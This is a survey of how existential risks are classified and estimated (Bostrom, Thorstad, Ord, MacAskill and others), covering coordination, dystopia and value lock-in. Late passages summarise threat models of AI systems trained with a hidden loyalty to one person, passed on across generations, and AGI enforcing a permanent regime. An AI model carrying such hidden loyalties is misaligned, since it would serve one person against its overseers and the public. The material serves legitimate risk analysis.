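William MacAskill and Guive Assadi give a further reason for doubt in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026). They think a group holding a star system could probably defend it even against a much richer attacker, because the distances are enormous and the defenders could threaten to destroy whatever the attacker wants. If so, factions that dislike each other could live apart indefinitely without wearing each other down through conflict. They might still race wastefully to claim territory at the start, but a treaty on space settlement could deal with that. Such a treaty would be a much more limited arrangement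 than a singleton, and would avoid some of the existential risks that Bostrom acknowledges coordination can bring.

### Whether the expected value is astronomical

Thorstad mainly criticizes Bostrom's figure of a hundred million lives. He accepts the moral assumption that it is good to add happy people to the world, but objects that the calculation treats the next billion years as something we either get in full or lose entirely. Humanity would have to survive ten million centuries, one after another. If the risk in each century is r, the chance of surviving all of them is (1 − r)^10,000,000. To have even a one in a hundred million chance of lasting that long, humanity would have to keep the risk per century below about two in a million. Thorstad cites estimates of around 15 to 20% for the present century, which is roughly a hundred thousand times higher.

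A cut in the total risk that looks tiny can therefore require an enormous cut in the risk per century, and most of that cut would have to happen in centuries we can barely influence. Thorstad thinks it is more honest to ask what we gain by lowering the risk in our own century while later risks stay the same.

The table applies Thorstad's model to Bostrom's case of a billion lives per century. If the risk is r in every century, humanity can expect (1 − r)/r further centuries, and lowering this century's risk by 10^−8 saves 10^9 × 10^−8 / r lives.

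| Risk in every century | Expected future lives | Lives saved by cutting this century's risk by 10^−8 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 billion | 50 |
| 1% | about 100 billion | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | about 1 trillion | 10,000 |

At a risk of 20% per century, the estimate falls from a hundred million lives to fifty. Bostrom's argument gets weaker as the assumed risk rises, because saving humanity from a pandemic achieves less if something else will probably kill it a few centuries later. Thorstad remarks that many people on both sides of the debate may have been supporting their opponents' position.

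The effect on spending decisions can be large. Thorstad examines a well-known estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie of the value of spending $250 billion to lower the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1% of its current level. Assuming humanity would otherwise last a million years, they used one of three models to estimate a cost of $18 to $50 per year of life saved. When Thorstad assumes a total existential risk of 20% per century and that the spending reduces risk only in this century, the cost rises to between $35,000 and $100,000. He puts the cost for the best global health charities at about $100. The most favourable of the three models still gives $250 to $1,000, which most governments would consider good value, though it is now more than the charities' cost.

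Thorstad also doubts that as many people will be born as Bostrom estimates. Bostrom assumes a stable population, but birth rates are below replacement level in most rich countries and falling elsewhere. Thorstad cites demographers who calculate that if the world settles at 1.66 births per woman, only about 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. A 10^−8 chance of saving all of them would save 200 to 300 lives in expectation. Thorstad accepts that nobody can predict birth rates thousands of years ahead, but Bostrom's assumption of a stable population of one billion is also a guess about them.

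Settling the stars would strengthen the case for spending on survival less than one might expect. In a model by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, humanity expands at a tenth of the speed of light, and a million dollars spent on survival does more good than the same money spent on health if extinction risk is below about 1.3% per century. When Thorstad adds a thousand years for each colony to grow before it sends out more ships, that threshold falls to about 0.15%.

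However, all of these figures treat the future risk as known. If we are unsure, we should average over the possibilities, and nearly all future people live in the safe ones. Suppose there is a 1% chance that risk falls to almost nothing after this century and stays there, so that humanity lasts the full billion years. The 10^−8 cut in risk is then worth about a million lives, even if the other 99% of cases add nothing. If the chance of lasting safety is one in a million, the cut is worth about a hundred lives.

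The disagreement is about how likely lasting safety is. Thorstad calls the optimistic view the Time of Perils Hypothesis and thinks the astronomical argument depends on it. Bostrom gives his reasons for believing something like it in his discussion of ruination, the class he added for completeness. He expects a mature civilisation to be very safe because it would live on many planets, have few dangerous inventions left to make and be able to consult superintelligent advisers. He adds that a civilisation which has avoided an ephemeral realization can probably solve its coordination problems. Anyone who thinks permanent global coordination is unrealistic should therefore be more sceptical of the figure of a hundred million lives.

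Thorstad's argument is limited because he models every existential catastrophe as extinction, so his figures do not apply to stagnation or flawed realization. His estimate of fifty lives saved is also small only because it is for a reduction of a millionth of a percentage point in this century's risk. On the same assumptions, lowering the risk by one percentage point would save fifty million lives.

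### The case from ordinary cost-benefit analysis

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that governments don't need to appeal to the far future to justify preventing catastrophes. They think the argument from astronomical value "overshoots". If nothing else mattered, Bostrom's own calculation would justify letting fifty million people die to lower existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point. Voters would never accept such a policy, and Shulman and Thornley think a democratic government should not base its plans on a premise that most of its citizens reject.

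"How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?" applies the cost-benefit analysis that governments already use for things like road safety to catastrophes that would kill at least five billion people. It uses Toby Ord's estimates of the risk over the next hundred years: 10% from artificial intelligence, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one such catastrophe is about 17% over the century, or 1.85% per decade. Since at least five out of nine billion people would die, an average American has about a 1% chance of dying this way in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

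If a package of measures removed a tenth of this risk, it would save an expected 340,000 lives among 340 million Americans. At $10 million per life, close to the value American agencies use, the package would be worth $3.4 trillion to the United States alone. Shulman and Thornley's suggestions include better protective equipment, prototype vaccines for the most dangerous virus families, and safer laboratories, which together would cost much less.

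The weak point is the estimates, most of all the one for artificial intelligence, which Shulman and Thornley themselves call the most speculative. But the argument can survive a large error. If the true risk is only a tenth as high, removing a tenth of it is still worth $340 billion. (The harder thing to estimate may be how much risk a given measure removes.)

Like the work by Jones that Leigh cites, this calculation implies that a large country should act without waiting for a treaty. But the same package is worth only about $50 billion to New Zealand, which has five million people. If it costs $400 billion, New Zealand will not buy it but will benefit if the United States does. Countries still need agreements to share such costs and to restrain dangerous activities that one country cannot stop by spending its own money.

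Cost-benefit analysis also covers only part of Bostrom's scheme. In Parfit's comparison, a war that kills 99% of people already does 99% of the harm of extinction by this measure, so governments have little extra reason to make sure that somebody survives. A regime that quietly ended technological progress would kill nobody and might not appear in the analysis at all. Shulman and Thornley reply that longtermists should try to persuade the public to pay for things like refuges, which help the living very little but could help civilisation recover. They believe that a policy based on cost-benefit analysis would still reduce existential risk almost as much as a strongly longtermist one. This is plausible for pandemics and nuclear war, where the same measures protect both the living and the future, but much less plausible for flawed realization.

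### Whose values the classes contain

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp object to the classes themselves, which they trace to a "techno-utopian approach" that combines three beliefs: that exploring enhanced or posthuman ways of living is valuable (transhumanism), that we should aim for the greatest total well-being (total utilitarianism), and that concern for the far future should sometimes determine what we do now (strong longtermism).

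Cremer and Kemp argue that few people hold all three beliefs. In one survey they cite, under a quarter of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% were men, and the median age was in the early thirties. This supports Cremer and Kemp's complaint that the usual definition reflects one group's values, though they acknowledge that it doesn't make the beliefs false.

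Their best example is permanent stagnation. The fair, sustainable society that lasts a billion years without much new technology would now count as plateauing, which is one form of it. Bostrom has a reply that does not depend on any of the three beliefs. He thinks we may be badly confused about what is valuable, so we should keep our options open until we understand more. A civilisation stuck on a plateau could not decide to cure ageing or leave a dying planet, while a mature one could still decide to live simply.

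This is a good reason to avoid closing off technology forever, but a weaker reason to keep developing it, because development can close off options too. Cremer and Kemp mention that human enhancement might produce a genetic caste system, and that a push into space might start an arms race. They also object to Bostrom's remark that without technology our chances of avoiding existential risk would be "nil". The remark is true by definition if stagnation counts as a catastrophe, but it doesn't show whether a particular technology is worth its dangers.

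Maxipok treats all existential catastrophes as equally bad, although a list of catastrophes does not have to. A worldwide ban on a technology might lower the chance of extinction by two percentage points but raise the chance of a comfortable permanent plateau by three. Under maxipok, the ban should be rejected because it reduces the probability of an OK outcome by one point. Someone who would be content on the plateau should support it. Contested values could do practical damage here, since a negotiator following maxipok would oppose a treaty that most people might want.

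Cremer and Kemp propose splitting the subject into four fields. Scientists would study the possible causes of global catastrophe in one and of human extinction in another. The remaining two, the ethics of extinction and the ethics of different kinds of society, would involve the public much more. They admit that the scientific and ethical questions overlap, and they give Bostrom some credit for stating his values openly, since a vague word like "potential" can hide the same assumptions.

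The proposal works well for extinction, which people can oppose for quite different reasons. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns thinks extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, and gives no weight to the billions who would never be born. She could still support the same treaty against engineered pandemics as Bostrom. The proposal works less well for flawed realization, because nobody can say what that risk is until they have settled some of the ethical questions.

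### Maxipok and the futures in between

MacAskill and Assadi accept much more of Bostrom's outlook. They care about the far future but reject maxipok because it ignores differences among the futures that count as OK. In their main example, small terrorist groups have acquired weapons that could kill everyone, and the world's governments must decide whether to unite. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but it would also be permanently more authoritarian and less diverse, making the whole future 5% less valuable.

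Maxipok favours the world government. To see why this might be a mistake, let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the average value of the future if we do avoid it. The gain from an action x over a baseline b is

(P_x − P_b) × K_b + P_x × (K_x − K_b).

The first term is the gain from the change in risk, and the second is the gain from the change in how good a surviving world is. If a free future is worth 100, the world government adds 0.01 × 100 = 1 through safety and subtracts 1 × 5 = 5 through authoritarianism, for a net loss of 4. It is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk by more than 5 percentage points.

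Maxipok would be safe to follow if the second term were always negligible. This rests on an assumption MacAskill and Assadi call "Dichotomy", that futures are either close to worthless or close to some very high value, and that nothing we do can put us in between. Bostrom has said that the concept of existential risk is less useful if futures vary continuously, but he has also suggested that any sufficiently good civilisation might gradually find its way to the best path. MacAskill and Assadi object that an immortal dictator might learn what is morally best and not care, or might refuse to listen to moral arguments in case they changed his mind.

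Dichotomy might also be true if value has a low upper limit. Perhaps a hundred billion happy people living in peace on a restored Earth would already be close to the best possible outcome, as would most futures without a catastrophe. MacAskill and Assadi find such a limit intuitive for good futures but not for bad ones, since ten times as much suffering seems about ten times as bad. If only goodness is limited, even a tiny chance of a future with vast suffering could outweigh everything else. Survival would then have negative expected value, and maxipok would be a terrible rule.

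A third defence of Dichotomy is that the best use of resources may be a thousand times better than any ordinary use, so anything less than the best is almost worthless. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about this, but they think it would not be enough to support Dichotomy, because different groups may divide the resources of space. If people who use them in the best way control 30% of those resources, the future is worth about 30% of the maximum, and a slightly better division would make it worth 31%. They propose that altruists work on "grand challenges", events in which our decisions change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%, whether or not an existential catastrophe is involved.

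In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Owen Cotton-Barratt objects that maxipok is a heuristic, so it cannot be false. He says it should be judged by how often it gives good advice compared with other rules people might follow. He also thinks MacAskill and Assadi attack an implausibly strong version of Dichotomy. He finds a weaker version more attractive, in which most of the things that could permanently lock us out of the best futures would leave us with less than 10% of the value. Those would already count as existential catastrophes, so maxipok would tell us to prevent them.

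This reply is fair to Bostrom, who proposed only a rule of thumb. But it does not help much with the world government, because a permanent loss of 5% is in the range the rule leaves out. International agreements seem especially likely to produce losses of that size, since they usually trade some freedom or diversity for safety, and states may find them hard to undo.

The terms of an agreement therefore matter as well as how much risk it removes. MacAskill and Assadi suggest that major treaties should expire unless states reauthorize them, and that a temporary ban on claiming resources in space would leave time to think. In their example, a world government that had to win renewed consent every twenty years might remove the same 1% risk with a loss much smaller than 5%. It is unclear whether states could enforce that condition against a government strong enough to stop every terrorist.

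## Ord's classification: extinction, collapse and dystopia

In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) sorts existential catastrophes into three classes by what becomes permanent: a world without humans (extinction), a world without civilisation (unrecoverable collapse), and a world with a civilisation permanently stuck in a terrible form (unrecoverable dystopia). In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord gave the examples of a disaster that ruins the environment so badly that people remain foragers forever, and a totalitarian regime that takes over the world and enslaves its people.

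Ord dates a catastrophe to the moment when humanity loses its last chance to avoid it, which may come long before anybody dies. He explained this in episode *#72* of the 80,000 Hours podcast (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020). If a huge asteroid is on its way, the catastrophe happens on the last day when people could still launch a mission to deflect it or start storing enough food.

A slow decline without any such moment falls outside all three classes. If humanity follows a bad path for millions of years and could turn back at any time but never does, Ord calls this a failure to achieve our potential rather than an existential catastrophe. Robert Wiblin, one of the interviewers, thought that surviving and then wasting the future was almost as likely as a catastrophe, so the classification leaves out a lot. Ord defends the exclusion by arguing that later generations can work on that problem,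 while only people alive now can get humanity through the present dangers.

### What happens to stagnation

Unlike Bostrom's 2013 classification, Ord's does not depend on whether humanity reaches technological maturity, and it has no separate class for permanent stagnation. The table shows roughly where Bostrom's outcomes would fit in Ord's scheme.

| Bostrom's outcome | Place in Ord's scheme |
|---|---|
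| Human extinction | Extinction |
| Stagnation: unrecovered collapse | Unrecoverable collapse |
| Stagnation: recurrent collapse | Probably unrecoverable collapse, although civilisation keeps returning for a while |
| Stagnation: plateauing | Unrecoverable dystopia if life on the plateau is bad enough, otherwise no catastrophe |
| Flawed realization | Usually unrecoverable dystopia |
| Subsequent ruination | Any of the three, depending on what is left |

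The change partly answers Cremer and Kemp's complaint about the fair, sustainable society that lasts a billion years without much new technology. Under Ord's scheme, whether that society counts as a catastrophe depends on how good life there is, not on how much new technology it develops.

But the answer still depends on one's moral theory. The EA Forum's article on dystopia defines a dystopia as a civilisation without most of the value it could have had. It notes that a classical utilitarian might apply the word to a world where everyone permanently has the quality of life of the most privileged people in today's richest countries, because a world designed to maximise happiness would be so much better, though few of the people living there would agree.

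Ord tries to avoid this dispute by describing only a minimum that humanity could achieve: better art, happier lives, deeper friendships and fewer early deaths. He told Wiblin and colleagues that visions of a radically altered humanity repel many readers, and that nobody has to create an alien world if they think it would be worse. Describing only a minimum gives people with different values a shared reason to protect the future, but it doesn't settle how far below the best possible future a world must fall before it counts as a dystopia.

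### Three kinds of dystopia

Ord classifies dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them. In an enforced dystopia, only some do. A small group holds power, benefits from it and suppresses everyone who objects. The EA Forum article gives George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* as the best-known fictional example and North Korea as a possible real example on a local scale. Ord doubts that today's technology could make such a regime permanent, but thinks that surveillance and reliable lie detection might.

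In an undesired dystopia, everyone helps to maintain a society that nobody wants, because what is sensible for each person is terrible for all of them together. Shortform's summary of Ord's book gives the example of companies that compete to have the lowest costs until most people live in bleak conditions on tiny wages. The EA Forum article borrows an example from the blogger Scott Alexander, in which a society has two rules: everyone must give themselves painful electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must join in killing anyone who breaks either rule. Every citizen hates the system but obeys it to stay alive.

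A desired dystopia is one that most people want. The article's example is Bostrom's rich world without consciousness, which people might reach by handing over more and more of their activities to digital minds. Its inhabitants might insist that their lives were worth living. Such a dystopia comes about when a mistake spreads. Ord remarks in *The Precipice* that truth is only one of the things that help an idea catch on, and that a culture of rigorous debate makes truth count for more.

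### Which dystopias are coordination failures

In the strict sense, a coordination failure is a situation that everyone would like to leave for the same alternative and could leave together, but that nobody can leave alone. Undesired dystopias fit this definition best, though their remedies vary.

In the shock society, refusing is dangerous only while most other people obey. Suppose it has a thousand members, and 600 refusers would be too many to kill. If 600 people can rely on each other to refuse on the same morning, the system ends, and nobody has a reason to restart it. All they need is a trustworthy way to communicate. Competition over wages is harder to stop because even if every company promises to pay decently, each can gain by breaking its promise while the others keep theirs. The two states that could each pay for a safety measure face the same problem, and solving it takes monitoring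 and penalties.

Some undesired dystopias might not be coordination failures. If two factions both hate the present system, but each would rather keep it than live under the other's plan, there is no alternative that everyone prefers.

Escaping an enforced dystopia would harm its rulers, so it doesn't fit the strict definition of a coordination problem. Their subjects do have a coordination problem among themselves, since a million people could overpower a thousand guards but the first few to try would die. The rulers work hard to stop them from solving it, for instance by reading messages and banning meetings. Better global coordination could stop such a regime from spreading, but it could also create the central authority that the regime later captures, so limits on power matter at least as much here as agreements between states.

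In a desired dystopia, most people get what they want, so coordination might only get them there sooner. To avoid it, people would need better judgement about facts and values. The distinction between desired and undesired dystopias can blur over time. For example, companies might replace conscious workers with unconscious machines only because their competitors do, but people who grow up afterwards might be happy with the result.

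### One in six

Ord also estimated the chance that each danger would cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. He told Wiblin and colleagues that these estimates were subjective, accurate at best to an order of magnitude, and that he didn't expect the book's evidence to force readers to accept them.

| Danger | Ord's 2020 estimate for the next 100 years |
|---|---|
| Unaligned artificial intelligence | 1 in 10 |
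| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| **All dangers, including others** | **1 in 6** |

"Unaligned" artificial intelligence means a system whose goals conflict with ours. Ord reached 1 in 10 by combining a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century with a 20% chance that humanity then loses control of its future. This estimate accounts for more than half of his total. If it were 1 in 100, the total would drop to roughly 1 in 12.

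Ord's figures for natural risks have a firmer basis because they draw on humanity's survival record, which Bostrom also cited. *Homo sapiens* has lasted about 2,000 centuries. If natural risks had a 1% chance of destroying humanity each century, the chance of lasting this long would be 0.99^2000, or about two in a billion. Ord concludes that the natural risk is probably below 1 in 2,000 per century.

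Ord's total also assumes that people will react to the dangers. If humanity carried on mostly ignoring them, he would put the risk at 1 in 3, and he thinks a serious effort could remove nearly all of the risk.

Ord, in *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, gave no new numbers, because his old ones were so heavily rounded and none had moved far. He did say which way he thought the four main risks had changed:

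- Climate risk was down. The world was no longer on the worst emissions path, and scientists had narrowed the likely warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C.
- Nuclear risk was up. Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last major treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals was due to expire in 2026, and a foundation that supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace had withdrawn.
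- Pandemic risk was mixed. Researchers had developed COVID-19 vaccines within a year, but experiments that make germs more dangerous continued much as before, and language models might help more people to misuse biology.
- The risk from AI was also mixed. Governments had begun to take it seriously, but the largest technology companies were now racing each other.

AI has changed so much since early 2024 that his verdict on it is the most dated of the four.

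### Critics of the estimates

Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, admires the book's scholarship. But in *Book Review* (2022), he objects to Ord's focus on only the most extreme catastrophes, his strong faith in civilisation's resilience and his use of quantitative risk analysis.

The objection about resilience could change the ranking of the dangers. Suppose the chance of a nuclear war that kills billions is 5% this century, the figure Shulman and Thornley use. If civilisation would recover from 98% of such wars, the existential risk is 1 in 1,000, which is Ord's estimate. If it would recover from only 80%, the risk is 1 in 100. Nobody has observed a recovery from a global collapse, so it is hard to say which assumption is better. Baum's complaint about extreme scenarios also matters, because a government might reasonably want to prevent a war that kills billions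 whether or not the survivors rebuild.

The volcanologists Mike Cassidy and Lara Mani criticise one estimate in the table, Ord's 1 in 10,000 chance that a volcanic eruption permanently destroys humanity's potential. They put the chance of a large explosive eruption this century at about 1 in 6. That doesn't show that Ord's figure is too low, because theirs covers any eruption of magnitude 7 or more, such as that of Tambora in Indonesia in 1815, which humanity survived. They offer no replacement for Ord's figure, and they think an explosive eruption is very unlikely to cause extinction directly.

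If both figures were right, about one in 1,700 of these eruptions would cause an existential catastrophe. In a comment on their article, Ord suggested separately estimating the chance that an eruption makes civilisation collapse and the chance that civilisation recovers. For example, a 1% chance of collapse and a 6% chance that the collapse is permanent would be consistent with his 1 in 10,000. Separate estimates would at least show where the disagreement lies.

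Cassidy and Mani object more convincingly to the use of the survival record. Civilisation is only about 10,000 years old, and the last eruption of magnitude 8 was 26,000 years ago, so humanity's long survival is little evidence that civilisation would survive one. Volcanic risk may also change over time. They cite research suggesting that climate change could make the cooling after a large eruption up to 60% stronger. An eruption like the one in Indonesia in 1257, which cooled the world by 2.5°C, might now cool it by about 4°C. Smaller eruptions near places such as the Strait of Malacca, where shipping routes and undersea cables converge, could also do worldwide damage.

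According to the corrections on the website of The Precipice, Ord mistakenly gave the frequency of the largest volcanic eruptions as one in 80,000 years instead of one in 800,000. This led him to overstate how much more dangerous supervolcanoes are than asteroids and comets, and he corrected "about 100 times" to "more than ten times". His 1 in 10,000 estimate of the risk from supervolcanoes is unchanged because he had used the correct frequency to calculate it.

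### Why peace is a safety measure

Ord also separates direct risks from risk factors. An asteroid is a direct risk because it could destroy humanity's potential by itself. A risk factor makes other catastrophes more likely. Ord measures a risk factor by how much the total risk would fall if the factor disappeared and everything else stayed the same.

Ord's main example is war between great powers. He told Wiblin and colleagues that removing any chance of such a war this century would eliminate about a tenth of all existential risk. He estimates the total risk at 1 in 6, so a tenth of it is 1 in 60, more than 150 times his estimate for all natural risks together. Countries at peace would build fewer weapons (the atomic bomb was developed during a world war) and could cooperate better on other dangers.

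Diplomacy cannot remove the whole chance of great-power war, but if it made such a war 1% less likely and the benefit were proportional, it would cut existential risk by 1 in 6,000. That is more than the total risk from nature. Diplomats working on tension between the United States and China may therefore do more for humanity's survival than astronomers looking for asteroids, although a list of hazards would not include that tension. The fraction of one tenth is a guess, however. The method of securing peace also matters, because a world conquered by one power would have no great-power wars but might be an enforced dystopia.

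Ord counts climate change as both a direct risk and a risk factor. He guesses that the direct risk is about 0.1%, and that climate change adds between 0.1% and 1% as a risk factor, mainly because disputes over it use up attention and goodwill that governments need for other problems. Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk think he underestimates the danger. Ord is sceptical of scenarios that need two rare disasters at once, since two independent events with a 1% chance each coincide only once in 10,000 cases. That argument fails if one disaster helps to cause the other. Cassidy and Mani suggest that a volcanic eruption could cause famine and mass migration, which might then lead to war.

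The contributions of risk factors can add up to more than the total risk. If a catastrophe requires both a war and a breakdown in disease monitoring, preventing either prevents the catastrophe, so each factor is counted as contributing the whole risk of that catastrophe. Ord worries that people will use the idea of risk factors to justify whatever they already wanted to work on. Almost any good cause, including better education, might reduce existential risk a little, but working on a specific, neglected danger is often a better use of one more person's time.

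### Existential security

Ord's case for coordination depends on the need to make existential risk low and keep it low, a goal he calls "existential security". *What is existential security*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces his calculation. If humanity reduced the risk to 1% per century and kept it there, it would survive for only another hundred centuries on average. If it started at 1% and then cut the risk by a tenth every century, the risks would be 1%, 0.9%, 0.81% and so on, which add up to 10%. Humanity would have a better than 90% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe.

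Ord describes this as a risk budget for the whole future, which each generation must avoid overspending. Thorstad's doubts about holding later generations to a bargain apply here too. Ord answers that some work, such as building an institution to manage existential risk, lowers the danger in many centuries at once, and that humanity might run out of dangerous new technologies to invent. But such an institution helps later centuries only if later generations keep it, and the harder its founders make it to abolish, the more it resembles a permanent regime. Ord sees some of this danger, and told Fitch that institutions determined never to fail might overreach and diminish humanity's potential in another way.

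National constitutions may offer a compromise. The article *To face down existential risks like climate change and nuclear war* cites them as proof that institutional limits can last for hundreds of years. Most can also be amended, which a permanent world authority might not allow. The article concedes that states would have to give up some sovereignty to create a world institution for existential risk, and that too few support the idea so far.

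In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord expects progress to take decades, starting with international norms, then treaties, then governance. He had once thought an obvious danger would unite humanity, but COVID-19 did so for only a few months before people split along the usual national and political lines.

Ord's concrete proposals are much more modest than his goal. They include renewing nuclear arms treaties, screening all synthetic DNA orders for dangerous pathogens, and requiring the highest-containment laboratories to disclose their accidents. In 2007 the foot-and-mouth virus escaped from such a laboratory in Britain through a badly maintained pipe. The government renewed the laboratory's licence, and the virus leaked again two weeks later.

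Ord also wants officials to represent future generations, perhaps with seats in the US Senate or the House of Lords. Wales has a commissioner for future generations, but Ord notes that the post has no binding power, and he believes its holder spends no time on threats to humanity. He isn't sure whether such posts lead to real representation or just let governments feel they have done enough. None of these measures would get an unwilling state to cooperate, which supports Baum's criticism that the book lacks a robust treatment of solutions.

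### The long reflection

Once humanity is safe, Ord wants it to spend as long as it needs, perhaps centuries, deciding what to do with its future, a period he calls the "long reflection". People would discuss questions such as whether to redesign human biology and how to govern other planets before making irreversible choices. Ord calculates in *The Precipice* that the expansion of the universe makes about one part in five billion of the reachable galaxies unreachable each year, so a thousand-year delay would lose only one part in five million.

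Arden Koehler, who interviewed Ord with Wiblin, suspected that the reflection would look more like ordinary politics, with its tribalism. Ord admitted that current debate falls far short of what he has in mind. If people's values cannot be reconciled, he would settle for the best compromise they can reach.

Ord often asks what humanity would do if it could act as a single wise agent. In *If Now Isn't the Most Influential Time Ever, When Is?*, the philosopher Kritika Maheshwari replies that a group counts as an agent only if it has some way of making rational decisions together, and that humanity seems to have none.

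The reflection would also fail if anyone refused to wait. One group that began to settle other stars on its own terms could make some of the irreversible choices for everyone else. Humanity would therefore need an enforceable agreement to delay, perhaps like the temporary ban on claiming space resources that MacAskill and Assadi suggest. States would have to reach this agreement while they still disagreed about what the future should be.

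## Value lock-in and the danger of a permanent world regime

Some of the irreversible choices that Ord wants humanity to postpone concern whose values will govern the future. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill treats the danger of settling this too early as a separate class of risk, which he calls "value lock-in". It occurs when one set of values, or a narrow range of them, comes to control the long-term future and can no longer be changed. His other classes are extinction, the collapse of civilisation, and stagnation, meaning a long halt in technological progress.

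Extinction or a permanent collapse would cut civilisation's future short, whereas lock-in could make that future much worse without shortening it. Bostrom counts permanent stagnation as a catastrophe in itself, while MacAskill lists stagnation largely because of what it might lead to. He worries that a society that stops inventing would remain exposed to nuclear weapons and engineered germs without the defences that later technology might provide. If each century in that condition carried a 10% risk of extinction, a thousand years of it would carry a 65% risk.

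### A loss without a disaster

Suppose a world government had formed in 1700, when slavery was legal in much of the world, and had permanently locked in the moral opinions of the powerful people of the day. That civilisation might still have discovered vaccines and electricity and grown richer every decade, and its historians would have recorded no catastrophe. MacAskill argues that abolition was not inevitable and depended heavily on a small group of campaigners, so an early lock-in could easily have prevented it. He also expects some of our current values to shock our descendants.

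*Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman (2022), gives the most careful definition of lock-in. A feature of the world becomes locked in at a particular time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards. Suppose ten ideologies each have a 10% chance of eventually governing the world, and after a war one of them has a 95% chance. The war has locked in that ideology, even if it takes centuries to win and even if it is a good one.

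A lock-in doesn't have to be an existential catastrophe. Ord's enforced dystopia would be a lock-in, but so would a permanent democracy or the slightly worse future in MacAskill and Assadi's example of a world government.

MacAskill now prefers the term "persistent path-dependence". In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, he explains that "lock-in" suggests a situation nobody can change. An immortal dictator, for example, could change his policies at any time but never does. MacAskill thinks the variance in the future's value, meaning the spread between the good and bad ways it might go, will fall by about a third this century. He expects most of that reduction to come from causes other than human extinction or an AI takeover.

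In *Liberalism Forever* (2026), Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib doubt that frozen values would matter so much. They think a future without moral progress could still be good if its inhabitants trade in efficient markets and govern themselves democratically, because markets serve selfish people fairly well. They concede that this is less convincing if welfare is something other than getting what one prefers. Their argument also depends heavily on the assumption of democracy, because the values of 1700 would have kept enslaved people from trading freely or voting at all.

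### How a regime could last

Nobody has yet built a regime that could preserve its values forever. In *The totalitarian threat*, a chapter in Bostrom and Ćirković's edited book, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) asks what would have to change for one to last. Rulers die, so a totalitarian regime survives only if the next leaders are as committed as the last. In a summary for Econlib (2005), Caplan explains why this is difficult while freer countries exist. Future leaders who learn from abroad may lose faith in the regime, but a regime that isolates them falls dangerously behind its rivals. The Soviet Union became less brutal after Stalin died, as did China after Mao. Nazi Germany's enemies destroyed it after twelve years, before it faced the problem of succession.

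A world regime could isolate everyone without falling behind rivals, because it would have none. It would still need reliable successors. In a passage he quotes in *Genetic Engineering Is Reproductive Freedom*, Caplan suggests that a regime might defend itself with genetic tests, since political orientation is partly inherited. In MacAskill's more radical example, if Stalin had been able to copy his mind onto a computer in the 1950s, he could have lived indefinitely and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself.

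The same technology might let a regime design its citizens. MacAskill thinks the rulers of a lasting dictatorship are more likely to create a population that sincerely supports them than to govern one that mostly hates them in secret, which is what people usually imagine. Rulers with sincere support would need no secret police. Those without it would depend on surveillance, and AI could monitor far more people than human agents can.

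A dictator also depends on helpers. Soldiers can refuse to fire, and officials can delay or leak. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes how advanced AI could make these people unnecessary. A head of state could replace soldiers and civil servants with machines that obey only him. Or the chief executive of an AI company could order its systems to build the next generation with a hidden loyalty to him. Each generation would pass that loyalty to the next, and eventually to a system the army bought. A small group might also keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to design weapons or break into military networks. Once in power, a ruler could replace even the allies who helped him.

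A coup in the country that leads in AI could spread to the rest of the world if that country had become much stronger than any other. This is one reason Forethought's report treats coups as a danger to established democracies and to everyone else.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman explain how a ruler's values could outlast the ruler. Their argument depends on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do more or less any intellectual work a human can. In the version in Forethought's essay, the world's dominant power writes a constitution and trains an AGI to understand and enforce it. It gives this AGI authority over every armed robot and police system, and stores copies of the AGI in several places. The regime reloads the original from time to time to check that the working systems have not drifted as they learn. MacAskill compares this check to calling up the ghosts of Madison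 and Hamilton to ask what the American constitution means.

Copying makes accidental loss very unlikely. Suppose there are five copies, each with an independent 1% chance of destruction per year, and the regime replaces any that it loses. The chance of losing all five in one year is 0.01^5, or one in ten billion. The larger danger to the regime would be a single cause that affected all five, such as a flaw in the original.

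A ruler does not need all of this at the start. MacAskill describes a government that can secure its power for only ten years, but uses that time to develop the means of holding on for another twenty, and then uses those twenty to secure another forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If each stage carried a 10% risk of failure, the regime would have only a 35% chance of getting through ten stages, which would take about ten thousand years. But if the risk halved at every stage, it would have an 81% chance of lasting forever. The same arithmetic gives humanity a good chance of permanent safety in Ord's calculation.

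### Doubts about the mechanism

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that MacAskill moves too quickly from immortality to fixed values. Hanson points out that cities and nations can last indefinitely while their values change greatly, and that software decays even though it can be copied perfectly. Immortals could also keep competing with each other. He thinks lock-in requires one power to take over the world and keep its values stable. He says the only route MacAskill gives for this is a sudden leap in a single AI's abilities, which Hanson considers unlikely. He adds that even a ruler of the whole Earth would probably meet rival aliens in about a billion years.

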